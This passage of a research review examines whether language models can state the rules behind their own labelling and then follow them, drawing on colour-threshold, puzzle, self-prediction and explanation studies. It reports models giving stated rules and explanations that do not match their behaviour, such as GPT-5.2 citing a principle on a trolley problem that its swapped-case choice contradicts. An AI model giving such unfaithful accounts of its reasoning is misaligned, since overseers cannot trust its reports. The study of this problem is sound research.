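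GPT-4's results on ArticulateRules look more like difficulty putting the rule into words, since it picked the right rule from two options every time but stated it only 72% of the time. However, picking is also easier because the model can check each option against the examples, so it could pick correctly without having had the rule in any form before it saw the options.

A third possibility is that the models had no short rule to report. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o did much better when the examples were close to the new case. With lists of five numbers, it was right 84% of the time if every number in every example was within one of the corresponding number in the new list, but only 49% of the time if none was. They suggest that models often work from the nearest examples, much as Perruchet and Pacteau's participants may have worked from familiar pairs of letters. They inferred this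 from behaviour, without looking inside the networks. If they are right, a faithful answer would be "I compared it with similar examples", but the prompts in these experiments only allow a rule as an answer.

The long lists of attributes in Liu and colleagues' experiment might be partly accurate. Suppose a model bases its labels on a weighted sum of all seven attributes. A list of allowed levels can't show that x1 counts for a lot and x6 for very little, so the model may name both. An experimenter could test this by changing x6 alone. If the labels sometimes change, the model's report is a crude description of something it really does when labelling, but if they never change, x6 doesn't belong in the report.

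### Can training close the gap?

Liu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,000 concepts of the "two of three or three of four" form, then tested it on concepts with combinations of attributes it had not seen.

| Training | Implicit predictions correct | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| On stating rules only | 50% | 96% |
| On stating rules and labelling | 98% | 97% |

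The model in the middle row stated the true concept almost every time, but its labels were no better than chance. Its stated rules therefore described the task correctly but not how it labelled. It would have scored nearly full marks on a test that only compared stated rules with the true ones.

Joint training brought both scores to about 97%, and the skill carried over to AND and OR concepts, which were not in the training. This is useful for getting a model to find and state rules, but we can learn little from it about introspection, because the training rewarded two correct answers and never asked the model to describe its own labelling. To see whether its reports had become faithful, we would need to check whether its stated rules predict its labelling mistakes. That would take a large test, because the model now makes so few mistakes.

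Sherburn and colleagues had much less success with GPT-3. They trained it on labelled strings until it was over 90% accurate on ten types of rule, even with altered strings, but it then stated none of the ten correctly. They also trained it to explain nine types and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each type in turn. Its explanations stayed at 0% accuracy for seven types and rose above 15% for only one. Its multiple-choice answers improved more, ending above chance for nine of the ten types.

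There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding that GPT-3 had a rule but no access to it. First, its labels may not have followed the simple rule as closely as they seemed to. When the researchers left one kind of alteration (adding formatting marks to the text) out of training, accuracy on that kind stayed above 90% for only three of the ten rules. Second, the training may have damaged the model's ability to state rules, just as training on rules alone pushed Qwen's labels down to chance. The difference in practice probably matters too, since GPT-3 saw 500 explanations covering a handful of rule types, while Qwen saw thousands of different concepts.

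### Mid-sized models and the strongest ones

All of these models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. Liu and colleagues' four models have 24 to 72 billion parameters. *Hero's Journey* covers newer models, but its commercial ones are small versions (GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash). It also limited each answer to 512 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

Stronger models have generally been better at stating rules. Success on ArticulateRules rose from 1% to 7% to 72% as the models improved, and consistency on ambiguous sequences rose from 67% to 82%. Today's best models would probably recover at least some of the OR concepts, so the near-zero recovery and the two-thirds agreement shouldn't be taken as estimates for them. The gap between labelling and stating has been more persistent, appearing in GPT-3, in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and in most of the tasks in *Hero's Journey*.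 Stronger models might still close it on rules this simple.

If models learn to get both the rule and the labels right, the test will become less useful for judging self-reports, because two right answers agree however the model produced them. Testing such models requires tasks with more than one right answer, such as ambiguous sequences, where a model can give one rule and follow another without making a mistake.

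## Do models obey a rule they have stated themselves?

Models don't always obey the rules they state, even when the rule is simple, so the fact that GPT-4 wrote its rule before its labels doesn't fully explain its 96% agreement. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models, which take images as well as text, how much of an object must have a colour before the object counts as that colour. They also showed the models partly coloured drawings and asked what colour each object was. The threshold question has no right answer, so calling a 40% red apple "red" is wrong only if it contradicts the model's own rule, such as a stated threshold of 50%.

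### Partly coloured apples and pentagons

The researchers collected black-and-white outline drawings of 220 objects and generated 25 simple shapes. A program coloured in small square patches until they covered a set share of the area, from 0% to 100% in 13 steps. This produced about 20,000 images of three kinds:

- objects in their usual colour, such as a red ant
- objects in an unusual colour, such as a blue strawberry
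- shapes, which have no usual colour, such as a yellow pentagon.

They asked for the rule in four ways:

- **Standard:** the image, the request for a rule and the colour question all come in one prompt.
- **Visual-prior:** the model sees the image and states a rule, then answers the colour question in a second turn.
- **Post-hoc:** the model sees the image and names the colour, then states a rule.
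- **Text-prior:** the model states a rule before seeing any image, then sees the image and names the colour.

Suppose a model states a threshold of *X*% and the colour covers *Y*% of the object. The model obeys its rule if it names the colour when *Y* ≥ *X* and answers "white" when *Y* < *X*. Nemitz and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of answers that follow the stated rule, which is the same kind of measure as GPT-4's agreement.

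GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with a familiar colour. That figure seems to describe the levels of colouring at which it broke the rule most often, because agreement with the stated rule was lowest when the colour covered 20% to 50% of the object and much higher towards 0% and 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5's lowest agreement was also about 40%, and Qwen3.5-9B's was close to 20%.

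The first three columns of figures below show the average gap, in percentage points, between how often a model named the colour and how often its own rule required it to, across the whole range of colouring. The last column shows how much the stated threshold rose from a blank drawing to a fully coloured one, based on the researchers' straight-line estimates for objects in their usual colour.

| Model | Usual colour | Unusual colour | Shapes | Rise in stated threshold |
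|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13 points |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 14.9 | 19 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.2 | 31.1 | 23.4 | 28 points |

Models typically broke their stated rule by naming a colour when far too little of the object was coloured. Once 20% of an object had its usual colour, all five models gave that colour for most objects. Every model except Claude Opus 4.6 also named a colour for 15% to 25% of the objects that had no colour.

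Nemitz and colleagues blame the models' knowledge of things' usual colours. The answers about blank drawings support this, since nothing in those drawings could have suggested red. The comparison between usual and unusual colours, which used largely the same drawings, also supports it. The gap was five to eight points larger for usual colours in GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku, but only about two points larger in Qwen and less than one in Claude Opus.

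This explanation works less well for the blue strawberry. The researchers suggest that once a model recognises a strawberry, the fruit's usual colour competes with the image and the stated rule. That should pull the model towards "red", but the models called mostly white strawberries "blue". Perhaps they treat the white parts of an object drawing as uncoloured paper, and so report the only colour they find. The experiment doesn't test this idea, which also wouldn't explain why the models did better on shapes.

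The object drawings also contain more lines than the shapes. About 34% of an object's pixels were already grey or black before colouring, compared with 14% of a shape's. Nemitz and colleagues tried to correct for this and still found agreement 5 to 32 points lower for objects in their usual colour than for shapes. But they matched images on the share coloured multiplied by the share of non-white pixels. At the average densities, this pairs an object that is 20% coloured with a shape that is about 48% coloured. These are not equally hard cases for a threshold rule, so I put more weight on the comparison between objects in usual and unusual colours.

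The models might also have misjudged how much colour there was. When the researchers asked for the percentage directly, Claude Opus and GPT-5-mini came close to the true figure, but GPT-5, Claude Haiku and Qwen tended to overestimate it. Misjudgement could explain some of the violations by those three models. It doesn't explain GPT-5-mini's violations well, unless that model judges coverage less carefully when it isn't asked for a number.

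### One apple, three thresholds

Claude Opus 4.6 followed its stated rules more closely than any other model, but its answers about a single apple that was 10% red show that a stated rule can be unstable.

| Way of asking | Stated threshold | Claude's estimate of the red area | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30% | – | red |
| Visual-prior | 30% | 15–25% | red |
| Post-hoc | 75% | 10–15% | white |
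| Text-prior | 65% | 30–40% | white |

In the visual-prior case, Claude wrote that the apple was mostly white, set a threshold above its own estimate and then answered "red" anyway. In the post-hoc case, it described 75% as the "industry standard for color detection", which suggests that it thought it was being asked for a good method of determining colours. The prompt did ask Claude to derive such a rule, not to predict its own answers. Some of the disagreement may come from this wording, since a model can recommend a method without claiming to use it.

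The stated thresholds also rose with the amount of colour in the image. Qwen's average threshold for objects in their usual colour went from 30% for a blank drawing to over 60% for a fully coloured one. As expected, the rise disappeared when models stated the rule before seeing an image. Nemitz and colleagues conclude that the models make up a threshold in response to the picture rather than retrieving one they already have. That seems right for prompts that included an image.

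A model with a more stable rule does not necessarily obey it better. GPT-5-mini often broke its stated threshold, even though that threshold hardly moved. Claude Opus's threshold moved about three times as far, but Claude Opus kept to its threshold better than any other model.

### Did people follow their own rules?

The researchers gave a sample of the same images to 173 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person judged 90 drawings by choosing between white, the colour used in the drawing and a third colour that wasn't there. Before or after judging the drawings, each person also set a slider to the percentage at which they would call an object a given colour.

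| When people stated the rule | Average stated threshold | Where they actually switched |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drawings | 60% | about 33% |
| After the drawings | 52% | about 26% |

People did badly on the measure used for the models. Their agreement with their stated rules fell to about 30% when half of the object was coloured, which is lower than GPT-5-mini's lowest rate. Nemitz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people follow their rules but misjudge the area. Someone who sees 33% coverage as 60% believes they are obeying a 60% rule.

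Some evidence supports this reading. In the group that stated its rule last, the stated threshold was eight points lower and the switching point was seven points lower. People were also least confident in the range where they most often broke their rule. Nemitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people overestimated coverage by 10% to 20% even in simple displays.

A sceptic would first object that, to explain the results, people would have to overestimate by 26 or 27 points, well above the figure from the earlier experiment. In *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT*, 40 radiologists estimated what percentage of a lung image was red. Their average error was about one point on straightforward images, and they overestimated by about ten points on images designed to mislead them. Nemitz and colleagues also cite *Overestimation of variability in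 ensembles of color value and size* (Warden, Witt and colleagues, 2025), but its participants saw nine circles and overestimated how much they varied in shade or size, which has no direct bearing on how much of an apple looks red.

The sceptic could also point out that the researchers asked the models, but not these participants, to estimate coverage. Asking the participants would have tested the explanation directly.

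The parallel shift between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks. People who set the slider first gave fewer colour answers over much of the range, so having to think about a threshold probably changed their judgements. But those who set it last had already finished judging, so the rule they stated can't have guided their judgements. They may have worked out a number from the answers they remembered, as a model can when it rereads its labels.

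Averages also don't show whether each person followed their own stated threshold. These thresholds varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points. If people obey their rules but share an error of perception, someone who states 80% should still switch later than someone who states 40%. That correlation would be much better evidence that people obey their rules than two group averages that move together.

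Nemitz and colleagues report that people's answers were over 80% consistent with the thresholds at which they actually switched. This shows that people judged consistently, but not that they could state their thresholds accurately.

Even allowing for these objections, people differed from models. People judged apples, blue strawberries and pentagons in much the same way, while the models' agreement with their stated rules depended on what the drawing showed. Knowledge about apples could not affect all three kinds of drawing alike, though an error in judging area could. So the human data are good evidence that people set aside what they knew about an object's usual colour, but only weak evidence that they followed the rule they stated.

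### Puzzles in which the answer followed the rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found much closer agreement on a set of visual puzzles called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change. The solver must find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The 480 puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside".

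The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which all reason at length before answering. Each model had to give a rule and a finished grid in one answer. The grids were images in one version of the task and tables of digits in the other, with each digit standing for a colour.

Members of the team then judged by hand whether each grid followed the rule that came with it. With digits, 92% to 98% of the grids followed the rule, depending on the model, compared with 94% to 97% with images. These figures leave out unclear rules and missing or malformed grids.

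The image result is harder to interpret because the models often stated the right rule and still produced the wrong grid. Gemini's rule captured the intended concept in 23.5% of the image puzzles, but only 5.8% of its grids were correct. For o3, the figures were 40.0% and 29.2%. The judges separately counted errors that seemed to come from misreading the picture, such as a grid of the wrong size or an object slightly out of place, and found them in 49% to 77% of the answers. A grid could therefore count as following its rule even though a program running that rule would have produced a different grid. Nemitz and colleagues make a similar allowance for people, attributing broken thresholds to misjudged areas.

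In the digit version, which doesn't have this problem, the models often stated rules other than the ones the puzzle designers intended. In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code number, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the colour codes are arbitrary. Overall, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because the rule was missing or too unclear to classify for about 19% of people's correct grids.

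When a model's grid matches an odd rule it stated, the match suggests that the two are connected, as a shared mistake would. If the model uses colour codes as described in its rules, changing the codes should affect its answers. Beger and colleagues tested this with a newer model, GPT-5.2, on a related set of puzzles. Its accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% when they replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". The drop is what we would expect if the model had been treating the digits as numbers, though it may simply be more used to digits.

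These results still don't show that the models reported a rule they already had. A reasoning model works through the puzzle in writing before it answers, so that reasoning could supply both the rule and the grid. The rules also changed between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category (intended, unintended or wrong) all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases.

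### Good rules, badly applied

An older experiment separated finding a rule from applying it. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 propose several rules for a set of examples. A program tested the rules on those examples and reported the errors, and GPT-4 then revised the best one. Either a program or GPT-4 applied the finished rule to new cases.

| Task | Correct when a program applied GPT-4's rule | Correct when GPT-4 applied it |
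|---|---|---|
| Which objects turn on a light | 82.5% | 77.8% |
| Translating made-up commands (MiniSCAN) | 93.3% | 67.6% |
| Transforming lists of numbers | 71.2% | 65.8% |
| Transforming small coloured grids | 18.7% | 10.8% |

GPT-4 did worse than the program on all four tasks, and by far the worst on MiniSCAN. A rule there might define a made-up word as "repeat whatever comes before it three times", and a long command requires applying several such rules inside one another. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over five attempts, didn't close the gap.

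Qiu and colleagues also found that all ten new MiniSCAN commands came out right for 85% of the rule sets when a program applied them, but for none when GPT-4 did. The zero makes GPT-4 seem worse at applying rules than it is. If GPT-4 gets each command right about two-thirds of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right only about 2% of the time.

These failures differ from Claude's with the apple. GPT-4 received only its rule and a new case, without the original examples, and applying the rule took many steps. Claude only had to compare two percentages it had just written down.

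### Why obedience varies

Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by having a program apply the rules instead of the model. Difficulty clearly matters, but it can't fully explain why models break rules they have stated, because they also break rules that take only a single comparison to apply.

The idea that familiar associations can lead models to depart from their stated rules also has some experimental support, from the comparison of usual and unusual colours. The lack of such associations might help to explain why GPT-4 kept so closely to its rules about blocks. People don't expect a rectangle to be blue, so GPT-4 had little outside knowledge that conflicted with "large or blue". But Loo and colleagues used only arbitrary objects like these, and no experiment here compares them with familiar objects on the same rule-learning task.

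Nemitz and colleagues varied the order of the answer and found violations whether the rule came before or after the colour, and whether or not both were in the same turn. The order made the most difference for shapes, where models named the colour most often with the visual-prior prompt and least often with the post-hoc one. The studies by Loo and colleagues and by Beger and colleagues each used only one order, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the high agreement they found.

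Two other explanations are plausible but untested. Part of the contrast may come from the scoring, because a percentage gives a definite answer for every drawing, while a judge can interpret a sentence about removing objects leniently. The contrast may also arise because the tasks differ in whether a model has an answer ready without the rule. A model can say "red" as soon as it recognises an apple, but it can't fill in a puzzle grid without first working out a method. The gap between labels and rules when models were asked for each separately fits this second explanation, since those models could label fairly well without being able to state a rule.

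One could test this by giving a model the rule, for instance by telling it to call an object red only at 62% or above. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes a similar test with models that play poker. None of the three models reliably followed a decision rule more often when it was included in the prompt. The reasons seem to differ between models. Haiku mainly struggled to apply the rule, whereas DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely misapplied it but used unreliable estimates of how strong its hand was. Both problems lower the same score, so to tell whether a model disobeyed its rule, an experimenter has to record what the model took the facts to be.

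## Can a model describe its behaviour better than an outsider could?

A model may state a rule and follow it without telling us anything we couldn't have worked out ourselves. To check, a researcher can give an outsider the same information, ask both to describe the model's behaviour, and compare their accuracy. If the outsider does as well, the model didn't need inside knowledge to give its report. Psychologists ran this test on people long before it could be run on language models.

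### Stockings and job applicants

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people explain their own behaviour mostly by judging what would plausibly have caused it. In one study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

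In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job applicant's file. Some files described her as attractive, gave her excellent academic credentials, or mentioned that she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each of the five factors had influenced each rating. Observers, who saw no file, guessed how such factors would influence their own ratings. The researchers measured each factor's actual effect by comparing the ratings of readers who had and hadn't encountered it.

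| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers accurately reported what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, correlating 0.98 with the real effects. Neither group was accurate about the other judgements. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had relied on the same common theories about what influences people. They proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

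Each of these correlations rests on only five factors, so they are less reliable than they look. They also compare averages. If the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, both could report this correctly and the average would still show no effect. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects, among other things, that similarity between participants and observers is a confounded test of whether people have access to their own reasoning. This objection has force when both groups are right, because a reader with real insight into her ratings of intelligence would have given much the same report as an observer with good common sense. So a tie with an outsider provides no evidence of inside knowledge, but doesn't rule it out.

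### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the outsider test on language models, where researchers can control what the outsider learns. They count a model's correct report of a fact as introspection if a stronger model doesn't report that fact, even when given the first model's training data.

The researchers asked models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might have to give the second letter of what it would write to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions were about whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, and the researchers checked each prediction by giving the model the original prompt in a separate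 conversation.

Models that hadn't been trained to predict their own behaviour were about as accurate at it as someone who always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained one model, M1, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model, M2, on the same number of examples of M1's behaviour. They then tested both on six sets of prompts not used in training.

| Model whose behaviour was the target | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other model |
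|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More examples wouldn't have helped the outsider much, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%.

The self-trained models also learned to predict more accurately how often their answers would have a given property, although their training examples contained only the most likely answer and nothing about the alternatives. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, and a well-calibrated model would predict "a" at that rate. In a test on sequences of animals, self-training cut the average error in these rates from 23.0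 to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3.

The advantage disappeared on harder questions. The models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. Llama could predict fairly well (74.5% accuracy) whether it would change an answer when challenged with a question such as "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, did slightly better (76.5%). The training also brought no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the skill currently has no practical use, because anyone who wants to know how a model would answer a question can ask it that question.

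### Looking inward, or running the task again?

Binder and colleagues propose that a model could succeed at this task by simulating itself. It would work out "Fuji" internally, as it would if it were about to write the word, and then find the second letter. This explanation fits the failures, since a network could hardly compose a whole film review before writing the first word of its answer. Binder and colleagues still count self-simulation as introspection, because their definition excludes only knowledge that comes from training data. It would not be enough for researchers who require a model to represent its own state.

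A related objection is that the results show only consistency. One network produces both the answer and the prediction, so the same quirks will affect both. Binder and colleagues accept that introspection can be seen as a form of consistency between a report and what it describes, but they reply that this consistency survives a change in behaviour. They trained the self-predicting GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour in the training data. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%.

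This is good evidence that the model wasn't just repeating memorised facts about itself. It is weaker evidence that the model's predictions are linked to its behaviour, since training on Claude's answers might have pushed both towards what Claude would say. Binder and colleagues think another model given the same training would be unlikely to change in the same way, but the experiment didn't include one.

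Even if self-simulation is a kind of self-knowledge, it doesn't by itself let a model report its rule. Someone who thinks of a cat can tell you that the word's second letter is "a" without knowing why a cat came to mind. Similarly, a model in the sorting task could predict by simulation that it would label a small blue circle True without knowing what rule it was using. It could simulate more labels and look for a rule that fits them, but an outsider with the same labels could do that too.

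### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Llama and GPT-4o might predict each other poorly simply because they behave differently. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) made this criticism in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and designed a test that accounts for it. They used 21 open models, including some that were nearly identical, such as copies of OLMo trained from different random starting weights.

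For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned:

Δdirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

They also asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If models can consult their own probabilities, a model's replies should follow its own Δdirect more closely than they follow that of a near-identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one's replies predicted the other's Δdirect, but being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity. On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. The researchers repeated the test with word prediction, using four sets of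 1,000 items that included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, and again found no advantage.

The models mostly answered the questions correctly, so confusion about the questions doesn't explain the low correlations. But the questions were about English and, like the prompt that asked GPT-4 for the rule behind the examples, didn't ask the model about itself. A model with access to its probabilities might therefore have had no reason to use them. The models also hadn't been trained to predict their own behaviour, and Binder and colleagues' models did poorly without that training too. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, though Binder and colleagues' test would have been harder if the outsider had been a near-twin of the model.

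One negative result comes from asking models about their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they pick words. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini directly to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes it took the question to be about body temperature. It could give a correct answer after writing a sentence and reflecting on it. Song and colleagues repeated this exercise with two GPT and two Gemini models in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, but varied the sentence, asking for a factual, neutral or "crazy" one about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2.

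Whatever the real temperature, the models nearly always reported that it was high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. The researchers then compared these self-reports with guesses by other models that had seen only the prompt and the sentence. Neither the self-reports nor the guesses were better than chance. This shows that the models were basing their reports on the style of the text, but temperature is unusually hard to introspect on. The program that picks the words normally applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network never receives the setting as an input. At best, the network could detect that its text contained words to which it had assigned low probabilities.

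### Introspect-Bench

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, reached a more positive conclusion without any special training. Their test, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of one's own response
- predict which side of an ethical dilemma one would choose after reasoning in writing
- identify which of five similar questions led to a given response
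- write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of the same model can guess.

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were also closer than its immediate answers to the choices it later made after reasoning.

These results deserve less weight than Binder and colleagues'. The outsiders weren't trained on the target's behaviour. The analysis also doesn't account for how similar the models were, which Song and colleagues objected to in the earlier work. Nearly all the models scored above 90% on the clue task, and two copies of one model might do well at it just because they associate the same words. In the dilemmas, asking a model to predict its considered choice may lead it to think more carefully, which could bring its prediction closer to its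 later choice even if it had no information about that choice in advance.

### How much do explanations help someone predict a model?

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations, which are closer to stated rules than bare predictions are. They took 1,000 pairs of real cases from each of seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and staff leaving their jobs. The cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and chest pain. One of 18 models gave a yes-or-no answer to the first case and explained it. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

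The score is again the share of the possible improvement that explanations deliver, which Mayne and colleagues call the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The explanations added 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is 34.7%. An NSG of 100% would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG would mean that they made predictions less accurate overall. Chen and colleagues' earlier measure did not include accuracy without explanations as a baseline.

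| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Explanations that misled all five predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest, so explanations don't simply become more informative as models become more capable. Explanations helped most on the diabetes data, with an average NSG of 42.8%, and least on trolley problems, at 6.0%. Some models' explanations made the predictions worse on the trolley problems, where Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%.

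The clearest example of a misleading explanation also came from a trolley problem. If GPT-5.2 did nothing, four men would die, and if it swerved, four women would. It chose to do nothing and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. GPT-5.2 didn't apply its stated rule consistently, since that rule fits only its first choice. A rule of sparing the women would fit both choices, but two choices aren't enough to show that it used that rule.

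Across the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead when a person's education or occupation changed, while changes in race, sex or age made little difference, so hidden social bias, as in this example, was not the main pattern. Some failures come from randomness in the models' answers. Mayne and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer the questions repeatedly and calculated that even someone who always knew its most likely answer would score an NSG of 77.8%. Qwen3-32B's actual score was 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

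The predictors' weaknesses inflated the gains from explanations. Without explanations, they often expected a model to change its answer when it didn't. The weakest predictor made this mistake in 39% of the cases where the model kept its answer, and explanations roughly halved that rate. An explanation could have this effect just by making the original answer sound well supported. The two strongest predictors gained only about five points, an NSG of about 24% by the same formula, while the others gained 11 or 12 points, an NSG of roughly a third.

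The evidence for inside knowledge is that a model's own explanations scored slightly higher, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, than explanations from models in other families. This lead held even when the outside model was stronger. Some of it may come from written reasoning that the outside model never saw, but the Gemma models don't produce such reasoning and still had a lead of 1.7 points.

### Which of these results are about rules?

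In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That is a fair summary, but most of the evidence isn't about rules. Binder and colleagues had models predict features of a single answer. Song and colleagues tested grammar, which has rules, but asked only which sentence or word was better. None of the tasks in Introspect-Bench requires a model to say how it decides.

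Mayne and colleagues' experiment comes closest. An explanation such as "the patient is too young for heart disease to be likely" works like a rule for similar cases, and the experiment used predictors to test whether the model followed it. But each explanation was about one answer, and the new case differed in only one or two features, whereas a stated rule for sorting blocks has to hold for every block. The models had also learned a good deal about the subjects in training, so the results may not apply to a rule that a model has just learned from examples.

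The same measure would be easy to use on the sorting task, but a high score could be misleading. With the Bayesian model's top rule as the outsider's baseline, the earlier rough estimates for GPT-4 give gains of about 63% on propositional rules and 87% on first-order rules, far above any that Mayne and colleagues found. But GPT-4 could simply follow the rule it had just written, whereas their models answered the second case without seeing their earlier explanation. A fair test would have the model sort without seeing its stated rule, and would compare it with an outsider that had seen just as many of the model's labels.

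### Can an outsider ever have the same information?

Nisbett and Wilson describe someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. Most people would guess that reason, but the party-goer can also check that none of their worst enemies came. They know more than an observer does, but their extra knowledge is about the party. A model's private written reasoning can give it a similar advantage, and so can its training. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that models may have learned about their own behaviour during training, which would explain the team's results without introspection.

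Naphade and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to begin its responses to certain prompts with particular words. The model could then answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although it had not been trained on such questions. An outsider with the training records could have answered them too. Under Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection, M2, the outside model, would have access to all of M1's training data, but in their experiments it saw only examples of M1's behaviour. They assume that this is roughly as good.

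Making the outsider more like the model removes some of these differences. If a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider with similar training and habits can, that is stronger evidence of introspection than doing better than a very different outsider. But an exact copy would have the same weights and so predict the model exactly as well as the model predicts itself, which means the test could not detect introspection even if the model were capable of it.

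Researchers also disagree about what the outsider should be allowed to do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) lets it see only the model's input and output text. By that standard, Binder and colleagues' results look like privileged access. Song and colleagues' paper on temperature requires the model to do better than any outsider that uses no more computation. If M1 works by simulating itself, it may fail this requirement, because an outsider could run M1 on the original prompt and read off the second letter with about the same amount of computation.

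An outsider who can run the model has an even greater advantage when the task is to state a rule. If the rule depends only on size, colour and shape, the outsider could have the model label all 27 kinds of object and then write down a rule that fits every label. The model's own statement couldn't predict those labels any better. But the outsider wouldn't know whether the model was using that rule, another rule that gives the same labels, or a weighted sum of features. If the model used a weighted sum and reported it, the report would add information that can't be inferred from the labels, but a test that scores only label predictions wouldn't give it a higher score.

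## Do the report and the behaviour have the same cause inside the network?

When a model decides by a weighted sum of features, researchers can ask it to report the weights. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to use randomly drawn weights, then asked for them. Because the weights were random, the models could not guess them from common knowledge, and the prompt contained no examples from which to work them out.

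### Random preferences

The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 invented agents. Macbeth was always choosing a condo, for example, and Thor a refrigerator. The two options on offer differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each agent had five weights between −100 and 100 and preferred the option with the higher score

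Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

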